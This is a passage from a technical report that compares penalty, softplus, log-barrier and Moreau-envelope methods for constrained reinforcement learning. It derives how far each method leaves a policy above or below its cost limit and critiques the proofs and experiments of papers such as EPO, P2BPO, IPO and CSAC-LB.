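Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO), the 2024 method of Gao and colleagues, addresses two complaints about P3O. One is the kink. The other is that a linear penalty is too weak to bring a policy back quickly from a large violation. EPO therefore combines a linear and a quadratic penalty,

Φ(x) = αx + (1 − α)x²,

and maximizes F_R − (1/ν) Φ(max(0, F_C)). Here F_R is the estimated improvement in reward and F_C the estimated constraint value of the new policy. Gao and colleagues write the penalty factor ν as μ, but it is a different quantity from the smoothing width. A smaller ν means a stronger penalty, and 1/ν corresponds to κ.

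The weight α depends on F_C, which measures how badly the policy violates the limit and is normalized across the samples in the replay buffer. α is 1 for F_C up to ½, 0.5 between ½ and 1, and 0 above 1. The penalty's slope is therefore constant for small violations, grows with F_C for medium ones and equals 2F_C for large ones. Two neural networks learn to predict the linear and squared excess cost from each state. Together with the weighting, they make up the "Penalty Metric Network".

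For this version, which still has a kink, Gao and colleagues prove that the limit of the penalized optima as ν shrinks to zero solves the constrained problem. With α = 1, the penalty is the hinge, which is exact for any ν below 1/λ*.

The version used in training replaces max(0, F_C) with a softplus of width 1, log(1 + exp(F_C)), and replaces the factor 1/ν with exp(F_C)/ν. The program detaches this second factor from the gradient, so it recomputes the factor as F_C changes but treats it as a constant when differentiating. The factor is meant to strengthen the penalty automatically during a large violation, so that ν needs fewer adjustments. Normalization matters here because exp(F_C) is 2.7 at F_C = 1 but 148 at F_C = 5.

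Gao and colleagues claim less for this version. They state that the constraint value still never increases as ν shrinks and that the policy converges to the feasible region. They do not claim that it converges to the constrained optimum, and the slope condition implies that it does not. What follows is an inference from their printed objective. Near and below the limit α = 1, so the slope that the gradient step applies to the cost is

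(1/ν) exp(g) × 1/(1 + exp(−g)) = (1/ν) exp(2g)/(1 + exp(g)).

This is the slope of an ordinary smooth penalty, (1/ν)[exp(g) − log(1 + exp(g))]. EPO therefore behaves as if it were minimizing that penalty, even though the detached factor means that it does not follow the gradient of its stated objective. Setting the slope equal to λ and writing p = νλ gives

u = log( (p + √(p² + 4p))/2 ).

As with a plain softplus, the offset is zero at p = ½, where 1/ν is twice the multiplier. For smaller ν, the offset is negative and has no lower bound. The table compares three penalties on a problem with a constant multiplier, with offsets in units of the normalized F_C.

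| p = νλ | Hinge | Softplus without the factor exp(F_C) | EPO as implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −2.20 | −0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −4.60 | −2.25 |
| 0.001 | 0 | −6.91 | −3.44 |

The exponential factor helps on both sides of the limit. It strengthens the penalty above the limit, which reduces the violation, and weakens it below the limit, which roughly halves the margin. But each further tenfold cut in ν moves the optimum about 1.15 units deeper into the safe region.

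EPO's implemented penalty keeps falling as the cost falls, even deep inside the limit. If its weight grows without bound, reducing cost eventually outweighs any reward, and the optimum approaches the policy with the lowest attainable cost. For a robot with a speed limit, that policy may be to stand still. The theorem for the unsmoothed version avoids this problem because that penalty is exactly zero for every safe policy. To recover the constrained optimum with the softplus, the smoothing width would have to shrink along with ν, but EPO keeps it at 1.

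How much this affects a real run depends on the schedule for ν. Algorithm 1 in the paper only requires each value of ν to be smaller than the last, so a run that stops at a moderate ν may finish close to the limit. The normalization also makes the margin hard to convert into cost, because a unit of F_C can correspond to different amounts of cost at different stages of training.

### The ablation against the hinge

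Gao and colleagues compared EPO with five other methods on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, using three seeds and a cost limit of 25. They report that EPO satisfied the constraint faster than the others and usually earned more reward. However, PPO-Lagrangian earned more on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with large swings in cost. CPO improved faster on Ant but took more than twice as long to train.

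Only one experiment isolates the effect of the smoothing. It replaces the smooth penalty with the ReLU version in PointGoal1, where a simple robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The paper concludes from the training curves that the smooth penalty made training more stable, especially near the limit, because it supplies a gradient on both sides of the limit.

The result is plausible, but smoothing does more than remove the kink. It also penalizes policies that are still safe, which can keep the average cost further below the limit, where noise in the cost estimate causes fewer violations. A hinge with a slightly lower cost limit would have the same effect. Comparing EPO with such a hinge, tuned to the same average cost, would separate the benefit of smoothness from the benefit of a margin. The existing result can't separate them because it comes from a single task with no reported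 measure of stability.

### P2BPO and its missing coefficient

In *P2BPO* (2024), Dey, Dasgupta and Dey present the softplus's slope below the limit as its main advantage. In their example, an agent fetches a diamond from a grid and incurs a cost of one for each hazardous square it crosses, with a limit of two. A hinge penalizes only the paths with a cost of three or more. Their "permeable" barrier also slightly penalizes the path with a cost of two, which they expect to reduce oscillation across the limit.

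P2BPO begins with a hinge whose coefficient χ adapts during training. After each iteration, χ increases by a learning rate times the current constraint value, and the program resets it to zero if it becomes negative. The paper then replaces the hinge with a softplus and arrives at the objective

−L_R + Σ (1/β) log(1 + exp(βϕ_i)),

where L_R is the estimated reward improvement, ϕ_i is the estimated value of constraint i, and β = 1/μ. The coefficient χ has disappeared. The pseudocode still updates χ at every step, but the loss that it uses to train the policy doesn't contain it.

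Without χ, the penalty is a softplus with κ = 1. The offset is then μ log(λ/(1 − λ)), so the optimum is on the limit only if λ = ½. If λ is 1 or more, no β can hold the policy near the limit, because β changes the width of the softplus but leaves its maximum slope at 1. The result also depends on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies λ by ten and can turn a safe optimum into an unsafe one.

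With χ restored, the method would have no offset once training settled, because χ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit or when χ is zero. If the constraint binds, χ would settle at 2λ*, the only coefficient at which a softplus penalty is exact. However, χ may oscillate instead of settling, since it follows the same update rule as a Lagrange multiplier.

The paper's performance guarantee obscures the problem by stating that the optimal values of the penalized and constrained problems differ by at most m ln 2/β for m constraints. The proof shows only that the penalized value is at most m ln 2/β above the constrained one. This is the earlier bound on the value gap, which limits the violation only if κ exceeds λ*. In the earlier linear example, −2x subject to x ≤ 1, the penalized objective with κ = 1 falls without bound as x grows, yet the proof's inequality still holds. According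 to the abstract, the constraints are also satisfied "with high probability", but the theorem contains no probability and no bound on the violation.

Dey and colleagues' own experiments nevertheless look good. They trained on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using three seeds and 15 million steps per run, and tested each policy for 128 episodes. On seven tasks, P2BPO had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. On the eighth, PointGoal1, it exceeded the limit with a cost of 27 ± 2.9. Its final cost was between 22 and 27 on six of the eight tasks.

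They also varied β on the Humanoid task. With β = 1 the cost oscillated and the reward was low, with β = 100 the cost fluctuated around the limit, and β = 10 gave the best balance. They warn that a larger β can raise both cost and reward. The higher cost fits the formula if λ is below ½, because a narrower softplus then leaves a smaller margin. If λ is between ½ and 1, a larger β should lower the cost instead.

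In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) later tested P2BPO with the same limit of 25 and got very different results. They left it out of their summary plot of eight tasks because its final cost was "off the charts", and suggested that the missing penalty coefficient might be responsible. Their full results are more mixed.

| Task | P2BPO's final cost | P2BPO's reward | Reward of PPO without a constraint |
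|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 125 ± 14 | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| PointPush | 43.8 ± 28.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| PointGoal | 39.6 ± 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Ant | 32.3 ± 8.9 | 3269 | 5402 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.0 ± 19.7 | 2928 | 6583 |
| Hopper | 13.2 ± 11.7 | 1573 | 1810 |
| RacecarCircle | 5.5 ± 8.0 | 15.7 | 40.8 |
| Humanoid | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 5293 | 6138 |

The cost exceeded the limit on five tasks, but on HalfCheetah the excess was tiny compared with the spread. The largest violation was on CarButton, where the cost was five times the limit. CarButton is a hard task, and all but one of the other constrained methods also exceeded the limit there, though by much less. Dey and colleagues had reported a cost of 24 on their version of the task.

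The missing coefficient may be part of the explanation, but it does not account for these numbers by itself. On CarButton, unconstrained PPO earned 12.1 more reward than P2BPO at an extra cost of about 253, so each unit of cost brought roughly 0.05 units of reward. A penalty with κ = 1 should easily outweigh that. On Ant, each unit of cost brought about 2.5 units of reward, so κ = 1 should have been far too weak, yet the cost ended only slightly above the limit. These estimates are crude because they assume that each policy earns close to the most reward possible at its cost, but the pattern is the opposite of what κ = 1 predicts.

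A common implementation detail could reconcile them. PPO programs often divide the reward advantages by their standard deviation, which divides the effective multiplier by the same number. This would lower λ on Ant, where rewards are large, and could raise it on CarButton, where they are small. If so, the coefficient is still the cause, but its effect depends on how the program scales rewards and costs. Incomplete training is another possible explanation.

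An even simpler explanation for the difference between the two papers is that Dey and colleagues' program may have included the adaptive coefficient χ that their printed objective omits. They used the same algorithm settings for every task, so a fixed coefficient should leave different offsets on tasks with different multipliers, unless the softplus is very narrow. Their final costs cluster around 25, as they would with an adaptive χ.

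### A later variant and an unrelated use of the softplus

Hazra and colleagues, two of whom also worked on P2BPO, later proposed a method that moves the smoothing entirely below the limit. They extend their objection to late penalties to EPO, but it applies only to EPO's theoretical objective, not to the softplus used in training. Their penalty has a constant slope η above the limit and a slope of η exp(g/a) below it, where a sets the width. They state that it gives the constrained optimum whenever η is at least the largest multiplier. The slope condition contradicts this for a single binding constraint, because if η exceeds λ, the optimum has a margin of a log(η/λ), which is zero only when η = λ. Unlike the softplus, this penalty never leaves a violation once η exceeds λ*, but it has no safe range of coefficients in which the margin is zero.

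Primal-dual methods can also use a softplus to keep the multiplier nonnegative, by storing an unrestricted number ω and using log(1 + exp(ω)) as the multiplier. The objective is still the Lagrangian f + λg, which is linear in g, so the softplus does not smooth the constraint penalty and causes no offset. If the constraint binds, ω stops changing only when g = 0. P2BPO instead keeps χ nonnegative by clipping it at zero. A program that contains a softplus can therefore still aim for the exact constrained optimum, provided the softplus acts on the multiplier rather than on the constraint value.

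## How far below the limit does a log barrier stop?

A log barrier stops the policy 1/(tλ) below the limit, where λ is the multiplier and a larger t means a weaker barrier. Its exact optimum never violates the constraint, and in a convex problem its reward is at most 1/t below the best reward the constraint allows, whatever the multiplier. A softplus penalty offers neither guarantee. The barrier is infinite at the limit and undefined beyond it, so an agent has no gradient to follow if it starts out unsafe or overestimates its cost enough to appear unsafe. Several training methods therefore replace part of the barrier with a finite penalty, which makes violations possible again.

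### The margin and its price

As t grows, the log barrier −(1/t) log(−g) approaches a function that is zero below the limit and infinite above it, whereas the softplus approximates the hinge. Minimizing f plus that function is equivalent to solving the constrained problem, so the barrier has no coefficient that must exceed λ*. Its only error is to keep the policy further below the limit than necessary.

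At a distance s below the limit, the barrier's slope is 1/(ts). At the optimum this slope equals the multiplier, so

s = 1/(tλ).

The barrier's slope rises from almost zero far below the limit to infinity at the limit, so it matches any positive multiplier at some point strictly below the limit. The barrier therefore leaves a margin even at a corner of the value function, where other smooth penalties can reach the limit exactly.

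As with the softplus, λ is the multiplier at the shifted limit, λ(−s), so in a convex problem the margin s is at most 1/(tλ*). In the earlier example of minimizing ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, λ(−s) = 2 + s, so the margin satisfies s(2 + s) = 1/t. With t = 2.5 the margin is 0.183, slightly below the bound of 0.2 given by λ* = 2.

The margin is widest where the constraint barely binds. Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 25 and t = 1. If each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, the robot's cost settles at 24.5. If each extra unit adds only 0.1, the cost settles at 15. The robot loses 1 unit of reward in both cases, because the loss is λ times the margin, and λ × 1/(tλ) = 1/t. If λ(u) varies and the problem is convex, the loss is at most 1/t. In the quadratic example with t = 2.5, the objective is 0.383 worse than at the constrained optimum, and the bound is 0.4.

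A log barrier worsens the objective even when the limit does not bind. If the constraint in the example is x ≤ 3, the unconstrained optimum already satisfies it and λ* = 0. The barrier with t = 2.5 still moves the optimum to x = 2.37, which worsens the objective by 0.2. With x ≤ 5, the optimum moves to 2.82 and the objective worsens by only 0.017.

A designer can therefore choose t from the amount of reward they are willing to lose, without knowing λ*. Changing the units of cost doesn't affect this choice, because multiplying g by a constant only adds a constant to the barrier. But multiplying all rewards by ten makes the share of reward lost at the same t ten times smaller.

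### Interior-point Policy Optimization

The log barrier was first used in policy optimization to limit the size of updates rather than safety costs. In *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, Zeng and Zhang (2018) applied it to the distance between the old and new policies, and their method reached a higher final reward than PPO on 34 of 49 Atari games. They warn that the optimum becomes harder to find as the barrier weakens. This is because the barrier's curvature at its optimum is tλ², which increases as the margin narrows.

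Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, applied the barrier to safety costs. Their method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, maximizes

L_CLIP(θ) + Σ_i (1/t) log(d_i − J_Ci(θ)),

where L_CLIP is PPO's clipped estimate of the improvement in reward, and J_Ci and d_i are the expected cost and the limit for constraint i. Adding a constraint only requires adding a logarithm, and the method needs no second derivatives, unlike CPO.

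Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that, with m constraints, L_CLIP at the optimum of this objective is at most m/t below the constrained optimum. Their proof starts at the optimum of the barrier objective, where the gradient is zero. If s_i is the margin for constraint i at that point and λ_i = 1/(t s_i), then the gradient of the Lagrangian with multipliers λ_i is also zero there. They conclude from this that the policy minimizes the Lagrangian, whose value there is −L_CLIP − m/t because each product λ_i s_i equals 1/t. The minimum of the Lagrangian is never above the constrained minimum of −L_CLIP, which gives the bound.

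Concluding that a point with zero gradient is a minimum requires convexity, which does not hold for a neural network policy, and the bound can fail without it. In the earlier example of minimizing −x² for x between 0 and 10, subject to x ≤ 1, the barrier optimum with t = 2.5 is x = 0.724. The objective there is −0.524, compared with −1 at the constrained optimum, so the loss is 0.476, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.4. With t = 2.4, the barrier optimum jumps to x = 0 and the loss is 1.

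For a CMDP, the bound holds over the full set of policies if the objective is the true return, because the value function is then convex, as Paternain and colleagues showed. But the theorem is about L_CLIP, which averages the advantage per step. The difference in return between two policies is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage, so with γ = 0.99, a loss of 1/t in L_CLIP can mean a loss of about 100/t in return.

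Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a primal-dual method on simulated robots, using ten seeds per experiment. IPO stopped well below the limit in one test on Point-Gather, the apple-collecting task from the P3O experiments, with two apples and eight bombs. When they loosened the limit from 0.1 bombs per episode to 1, IPO and CPO both earned about as much reward as unconstrained training. CPO's policy collected about 1 bomb, more than the 0.8 of an untrained policy, while IPO's collected about 0.25.

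The margin formula offers a simpler explanation for this result than Liu and colleagues' view that IPO keeps looking for a better policy after it has satisfied the constraint. The limit was so loose that the multiplier was close to zero, and the barrier rewards any reduction in cost that sacrifices little enough return. Hitting fewer bombs is welcome in this task, but the designer had not asked for it, and an exact penalty does not reward it.

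They also found that a larger t gives a higher reward, a higher cost and slower convergence. The first two effects follow from the formula. Because reward and cost both rise with t, they suggest finding t by binary search, and they usually start from the largest return in the task. This starting value makes the margin very sensitive to the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both t and λ by ten, so the margin shrinks a hundredfold.

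The exact optimum satisfies the constraint for every t, so in theory nobody should need to search for a t that works. The need for a search suggests that training does not settle at the exact optimum, and when the margin is narrow, even a small error can violate the constraint.

### Why the pure barrier is hard to train with

A barrier needs a safe policy before the first gradient step, and a randomly initialized network may not provide one. Classical interior-point methods first solve a separate problem, called phase I, to find a point that satisfies every constraint. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, point out that for a deep network this is itself a hard constrained problem. Capping the penalty at a large value avoids the undefined logarithm, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*,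 explain that the capped part is flat, so the agent receives no gradient from the constraint while violating it.

Sampling error can also make a safe policy look unsafe. The robot with λ = 2 and t = 1 settles 0.5 below its limit. If the cost estimate from a batch of trajectories has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate exceeds the limit in about 31% of batches, and the barrier is undefined for those batches. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 22 times as many trajectories per batch. A smaller t would widen the margin instead, but the robot would lose more reward.

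Cost estimates below the limit can still distort the gradient, because the barrier weights the cost gradient by the reciprocal of the distance to the limit. Suppose the true distance is 0.5 and its estimate is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The reciprocals are 4 and 1.33, which average 2.67 instead of the correct 2, so the average weight is a third too large. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimated barrier gradient is biased even if the estimates of the cost and its gradient are not. It can also be heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are fairly common.

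*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) notes that the barrier's gradient grows to infinity near the boundary, so the barrier is smooth only locally. A step size that works well in the middle of the safe region can carry a policy that starts near the boundary across it.

### Linear extensions and relaxed barriers

Kervadec and colleagues keep the logarithm until the distance to the limit is 1/t² and then continue with a straight line:

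−(1/t) log(−g) for g ≤ −1/t²,

tg − (1/t) log(1/t²) + 1/t for g > −1/t².

The logarithm and the line both have slope t at the switching point, so they join without a kink. The penalty is finite everywhere, which lets training start from any network. Kervadec and colleagues used it for image segmentation, where a constraint might keep the size of a predicted region below a known maximum.

The slope never exceeds t, so t must now exceed the multiplier, just as κ must for a hinge. If it does, the margin is still 1/(tλ), because the stopping point lies on the logarithmic part. If t is too small, the cost rises until the multiplier λ(u) falls to t. The table shows both cases for the quadratic example, where λ* = 2.

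| t | Where the line begins | Offset with the pure barrier | Offset with the linear extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.414 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.444 | −0.291 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.225 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.16 | −0.183 | −0.183 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −0.095 | −0.095 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.049 | −0.049 |

At t = 2, the optimum is on the limit only because the slope of the line happens to equal λ*. For smaller t, the pure barrier leaves a wide margin, but the extended barrier permits a large violation. The extended barrier's optimum also depends on the units of cost. Measuring energy use in kilojoules instead of joules multiplies λ by 1,000 and can push it above t, but it doesn't change the pure barrier's optimum.

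Kervadec and colleagues extend the m/t bound on the duality gap to this penalty, but the bound does not rule out a violation. At t = 1 in the table, the objective is 0.5, better than the constrained optimum of 2, so the bound holds easily. They claim near-optimality only for feasible solutions of convex problems.

They also give a reason to prefer barriers when there are several constraints. With a penalty that is flat below the limit, a step that fixes one violation can cause another, and training may alternate between the two. A barrier makes this less likely because its slope grows as the network approaches a limit. *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) uses the same extension for this purpose and raises t during training, which gradually moves the barrier closer to the limit.

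Relaxed barriers come from model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead and repeatedly updates its plan. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) uses a relaxed barrier to train vehicle controllers. Within a small distance δ of the limit, the barrier replaces the logarithm with another increasing function whose curvature is no greater than the logarithm's at δ. This keeps the gradient bounded throughout the safe region.

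A quadratic that continues the logarithm's slope and curvature meets these conditions. Its slope keeps rising above the limit, so it can match any multiplier, although possibly only after a violation. For multipliers above 1/(tδ), the offset is

u = tδ²λ − 2δ,

which is a violation once λ exceeds 2/(tδ). With t = 2.5 and δ = 0.16, the linear and quadratic versions both match the pure barrier for multipliers up to 2.5. If the multiplier is 8 at every cost, the linear extension cannot hold the policy at all, while the quadratic one limits the violation to 0.19. A relaxed barrier is therefore safer when the designer has badly underestimated λ, but its gradients grow with the size of the violation.

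### CSAC-LB

CSAC-LB (Zhang et al., 2024) adds an extended barrier to Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. A second network, the safety critic, predicts each action's future cost, and the barrier penalizes high predictions. The method is designed to recover quickly from unsafe policies, not to avoid every violation during training.

Zhang and colleagues modify the barrier so that the optimum moves to the other side of the limit. They observe that the barrier's small slope below the limit can make a policy too cautious, and they remove that slope by passing the predicted cost through a ReLU and moving the barrier one unit to the right. If e is the excess of the predicted cost over the limit, the penalty is zero for e ≤ 0, −(1/t) log(1 − e) for small positive e, and a line of slope t (μ in their notation) for larger e. This is an exterior penalty, which starts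 only at the limit.

The slope jumps from 0 to 1/t at the limit, so the new penalty has a kink. Applied to the average cost, it would be exact for multipliers up to 1/t. For multipliers between 1/t and t, the violation is

e = 1 − 1/(tλ).

This is the usual barrier margin, measured from a wall one unit above the limit. Raising t brings the optimum closer to that wall, which increases the violation. In the quadratic example the violation is 0.63 with t = 2, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, and 0.91 with t = 10. A violation of almost one unit is minor if the limit is 25 but serious if the limit is 0.1. In CSAC-LB the penalty acts on the critic's prediction for each sampled state and action, so the formula is only a guide to the average cost.

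The paper states without proof that the gap between the constrained and penalized optimal values is at most zero. This bound holds for any penalty that is zero below the limit, but it still allows the penalized optimum to be better than the constrained one by violating the limit. In the quadratic example with t = 2, the penalized value is 1.44, while the constrained optimum is 2.

In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to save energy while keeping its speed within 20% of a target. Zhang and colleagues trained four methods with five seeds each, at targets of 0.375 and 0.9 meters per second. Only CSAC-LB learned both tasks, and only its policy worked when they transferred it to a real robot. These results support using a gradient that still works after a violation, but the experiments did not test how close the cost settles to its limit. In the journal version, which has the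 same title, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the larger of two critics' cost predictions to avoid underestimating violations. Overestimating cost pushes the policy toward safety, so it may offset some of the violation the shifted barrier permits.

### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Kervadec and colleagues' linear extension without the shift, so the penalty starts to act before a violation. They argue that Lagrangian methods react too late because their penalty is zero below the limit. A hinge penalty is zero there, but the Lagrangian term λg has the same slope on both sides of the limit. Their criticism that the multiplier lags is fairer.

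The method also gives the agent a bonus near the limit to encourage exploration that reduces cost. Yang and colleagues bound the duality gap by m/τ plus the largest possible total bonus, where τ is their name for t. Their proof has the same weakness as IPO's, because it treats a policy with an approximately zero gradient as an optimum of the Lagrangian. They also state that the method's cumulative violation falls below that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound. Their proof of this compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its own objective, but a higher lower bound does not show that a method improves more, let alone that it violates the constraint less.

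The experiments are more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots under speed limits, with six seeds per method, and set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained policy. The table compares their method with TRPO-Lagrangian, which learns a multiplier, and includes 95% confidence intervals for the costs.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost, proactive method | Cost, TRPO-Lagrangian | Return, proactive method | Return, TRPO-Lagrangian |
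|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239.5 ± 3.3 | 259.8 ± 40.1 | 1342 | 1307 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 313.3 ± 18.0 | 295.8 ± 61.1 | 3573 | 2786 |
| Ant | 465 | 448.5 ± 8.6 | 466.6 ± 109.8 | 3752 | 3444 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 431.8 ± 15.9 | 515.3 ± 294.2 | 3747 | 3303 |

The proactive method's costs are 4 to 6% below the limits, and all four confidence intervals lie entirely below them. A barrier with a sufficiently large τ should produce this margin, though the bonus may also contribute to it. Yang and colleagues found that a larger τ raises both return and cost, and Liu and colleagues found the same with IPO.

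The proactive method also had the highest mean return of the five methods on every task, even though a barrier lowers the return at its optimum. On three tasks it had a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian at a lower mean cost. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore fell well short of the best return attainable at its cost, by more than the barrier lowered the proactive method's return. The proactive method's much narrower confidence intervals for cost suggest that steadier training contributed to its higher return.

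### Keeping every policy safe during training

LB-SGD, the method of Usmanova and colleagues, keeps the pure barrier and controls the step size instead. It requires a starting policy known to be safe and bounds on how quickly the gradients of the objective and constraints can change. At each step, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the distance to each limit. It then chooses a step short enough that no distance can shrink by more than half. For example, a policy 0.4 below the limit is still at least 0.2 below it after the step. A second cap on the step size keeps the barrier's gradient from changing too much during the step. With high probability, every policy the agent tries is then safe, including those early in training.

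If the objective and constraints are convex, LB-SGD is guaranteed to come within ε of the constrained optimum after a number of samples that grows roughly as ε⁻⁶. Without convexity, it is guaranteed to find only an approximate first-order solution, and the number of samples grows as ε⁻⁷. At that solution the constraints hold, the gradient of the Lagrangian is at most ε in size, and each multiplier times its margin is at most ε. At the exact barrier optimum that product is 1/t, so ε corresponds to the barrier's loss of reward. Halving ε takes about 64 times as many samples in the convex case and 128 times in the nonconvex case.

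Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to CMDPs and supply an argument missing from IPO's proof. They show that when the barrier's gradient is zero at a policy, its return falls short of the best attainable by at most m/t plus an error that depends on how well the policy class can represent good policies. The result holds without convexity but assumes that the policy keeps exploring. Softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, fail this condition as they become deterministic, so the designer has to restrict their parameters.

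They also calculate that, for a given t and a given accuracy of the barrier gradient, the number of trajectories needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the distance s to the limit. The gradient contains 1/s, and an error of e in the cost estimate changes 1/s by about e/s². To keep this change constant, e must shrink in proportion to s². Since e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, that number must grow as 1/s⁴. A policy half as far from the limit therefore needs 16 times as many trajectories for each step.

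Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, the policy stays at least a fixed multiple of 1/t below the limit throughout training. This margin bounds the amount of data needed per step. The proof assumes that whenever the policy is near one or more limits, some direction leads away from all of them. Without this assumption, the policy can come exponentially close to a limit as t grows. The total number of samples grows roughly as ε⁻⁶, compared with ε⁻⁴ for a leading primal-dual method, but that method guarantees only that the violation averaged over training is zero.

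The constants in the bound are far too large for planning a real run. With one constraint and γ = 0.99, the bound contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²², or 10⁴⁴. In Ni and Kamgarpour's small grid-world experiments, LB-SGD stayed safe and found the optimal policy. IPO also stayed safe, but only after they tuned its step size by hand.

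## How much violation does a Moreau envelope permit?

A Moreau envelope of the hinge penalty lets the policy exceed a binding limit by μλ, where μ is the smoothing width and λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Raising the penalty coefficient κ further above λ doesn't reduce this violation. The quadratic penalty, which is much more common in reinforcement learning, permits the same violation because the envelope approaches it as κ grows without bound. Applying the envelope to the whole penalized objective keeps the optimum on the limit, but each evaluation then requires solving another optimization problem.

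### The envelope and its offset

The Moreau envelope of the hinge penalty is

M(g) = min over z of κ max(0, z) + (g − z)²/(2μ).

Here z stands in for the constraint value g. Moving z below g lowers the hinge term but adds a squared distance. Each unit of movement saves κ while z is positive and costs (g − z)/μ, which gives three cases:

- If g ≤ 0, the hinge is already zero, so z = g and M = 0.
- If g is between 0 and κμ, the saving exceeds the cost all the way down to z = 0, so M = g²/(2μ).
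- If g is above κμ, z stops at g − κμ, where the cost has risen to κ, so M = κg − κ²μ/2.

This is the linear-quadratic penalty that Pinar and Zenios analyzed, with a quadratic stretch of length κμ. It is also a one-sided version of the Huber loss from statistics. Its slope is zero below the limit, g/μ on the quadratic stretch and κ beyond it. Its curvature on the quadratic stretch is L = 1/μ.

At the optimum the slope equals the multiplier. If κ is larger than λ, this happens on the quadratic stretch, and the offset is

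u = μλ.

Suppose the robot has a cost limit of 25, each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, and μ = 1. Its cost settles at 27, whether κ is 3 or 300. If each extra unit adds only 0.1 units of reward, the cost settles at 25.1. The violation is therefore largest where the constraint binds hardest, whereas a log barrier leaves its widest margin where the constraint barely binds. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the violation by ten.

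The violation persists because the envelope weights the cost gradient by g/μ, up to a maximum of κ. Holding the policy in place requires a weight of λ, which the envelope gives only when the violation g equals μλ. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the envelope, in this report's notation, as the maximum of yg − μy²/2 over weights y between 0 and κ. The squared term pulls the weight toward zero, so the slope at the limit is zero. The softplus has an entropy term instead, which pulls the weight toward κ/2.

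Strictly, λ in the formula is λ(u), so in a convex problem the violation is at most μλ*. In the earlier example, which minimizes ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the condition is u/μ = 2 − u, which gives u = 2μ/(1 + μ). With curvature 10, μ is 0.1 and the violation is 2/11, or about 0.18. The objective is 0.347 lower than at the constrained optimum.

No penalty that is flat below the limit can permit a smaller violation at this curvature, because 2/11 is the lower bound derived earlier for such penalties. A softplus with the same curvature has a smaller violation at κ = 3, but at κ = 20 it leaves a margin of 0.889, whereas the envelope still permits a violation of 0.18. With an envelope, a designer can therefore set κ high and needs to guess λ only to choose μ. If λ turns out to be twice the guess, the violation is at most twice as large as planned, provided κ is still above λ.

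### Two places for the coefficient

Some papers smooth max(0, g) first and multiply by κ afterwards. If ν is the width used for that envelope, the penalty's slope is κg/ν for g between 0 and ν, so the offset is

u = νλ/κ.

The two forms describe the same function when ν = κμ. The width ν is the length of the quadratic stretch, in units of cost, while μ is the reciprocal of the curvature. The table shows how the quadratic example changes as κ rises with either μ or ν fixed at 0.1.

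| κ | Violation with κ inside, μ = 0.1 | Curvature | Violation with κ outside, ν = 0.1 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 10 | 0.095 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 10 | 0.065 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 10 | 0.020 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.182 | 10 | 0.002 | 1,000 |

At κ = 1, both penalties are too weak, and the violation is the same as with the unsmoothed hinge. Above κ = 1, increasing κ appears to reduce the violation in the outside form, but only because it also increases the penalty's curvature.

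Both forms appear in recent work. Chen and colleagues put the coefficient inside and average the penalty over m constraints, which multiplies each offset by m. Liu and Xu (2025), in *A SPIDER-type stochastic subgradient method for expectation-constrained nonconvex nonsmooth optimization*, put it outside. *Huber Loss-Based Penalty Approach to Problems with Linear Constraints* (2023) controls the slope and curvature separately, with one parameter for the slope and a ratio of two parameters for the curvature. With κ = 20, using the wrong formula misjudges the violation by a factor of 20.

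### The quadratic penalty

If κ grows while μ stays fixed, the quadratic stretch, which ends at κμ, extends over every possible violation, and the envelope becomes the ordinary quadratic penalty, max(0, g)²/(2μ). The offset is still μλ because the optimum was already on the quadratic stretch. In the form κ max(0, g)² used earlier, the curvature is 2κ and the offset is λ/(2κ), so a coefficient of 5 gives curvature 10 and the same violation of 2/11.

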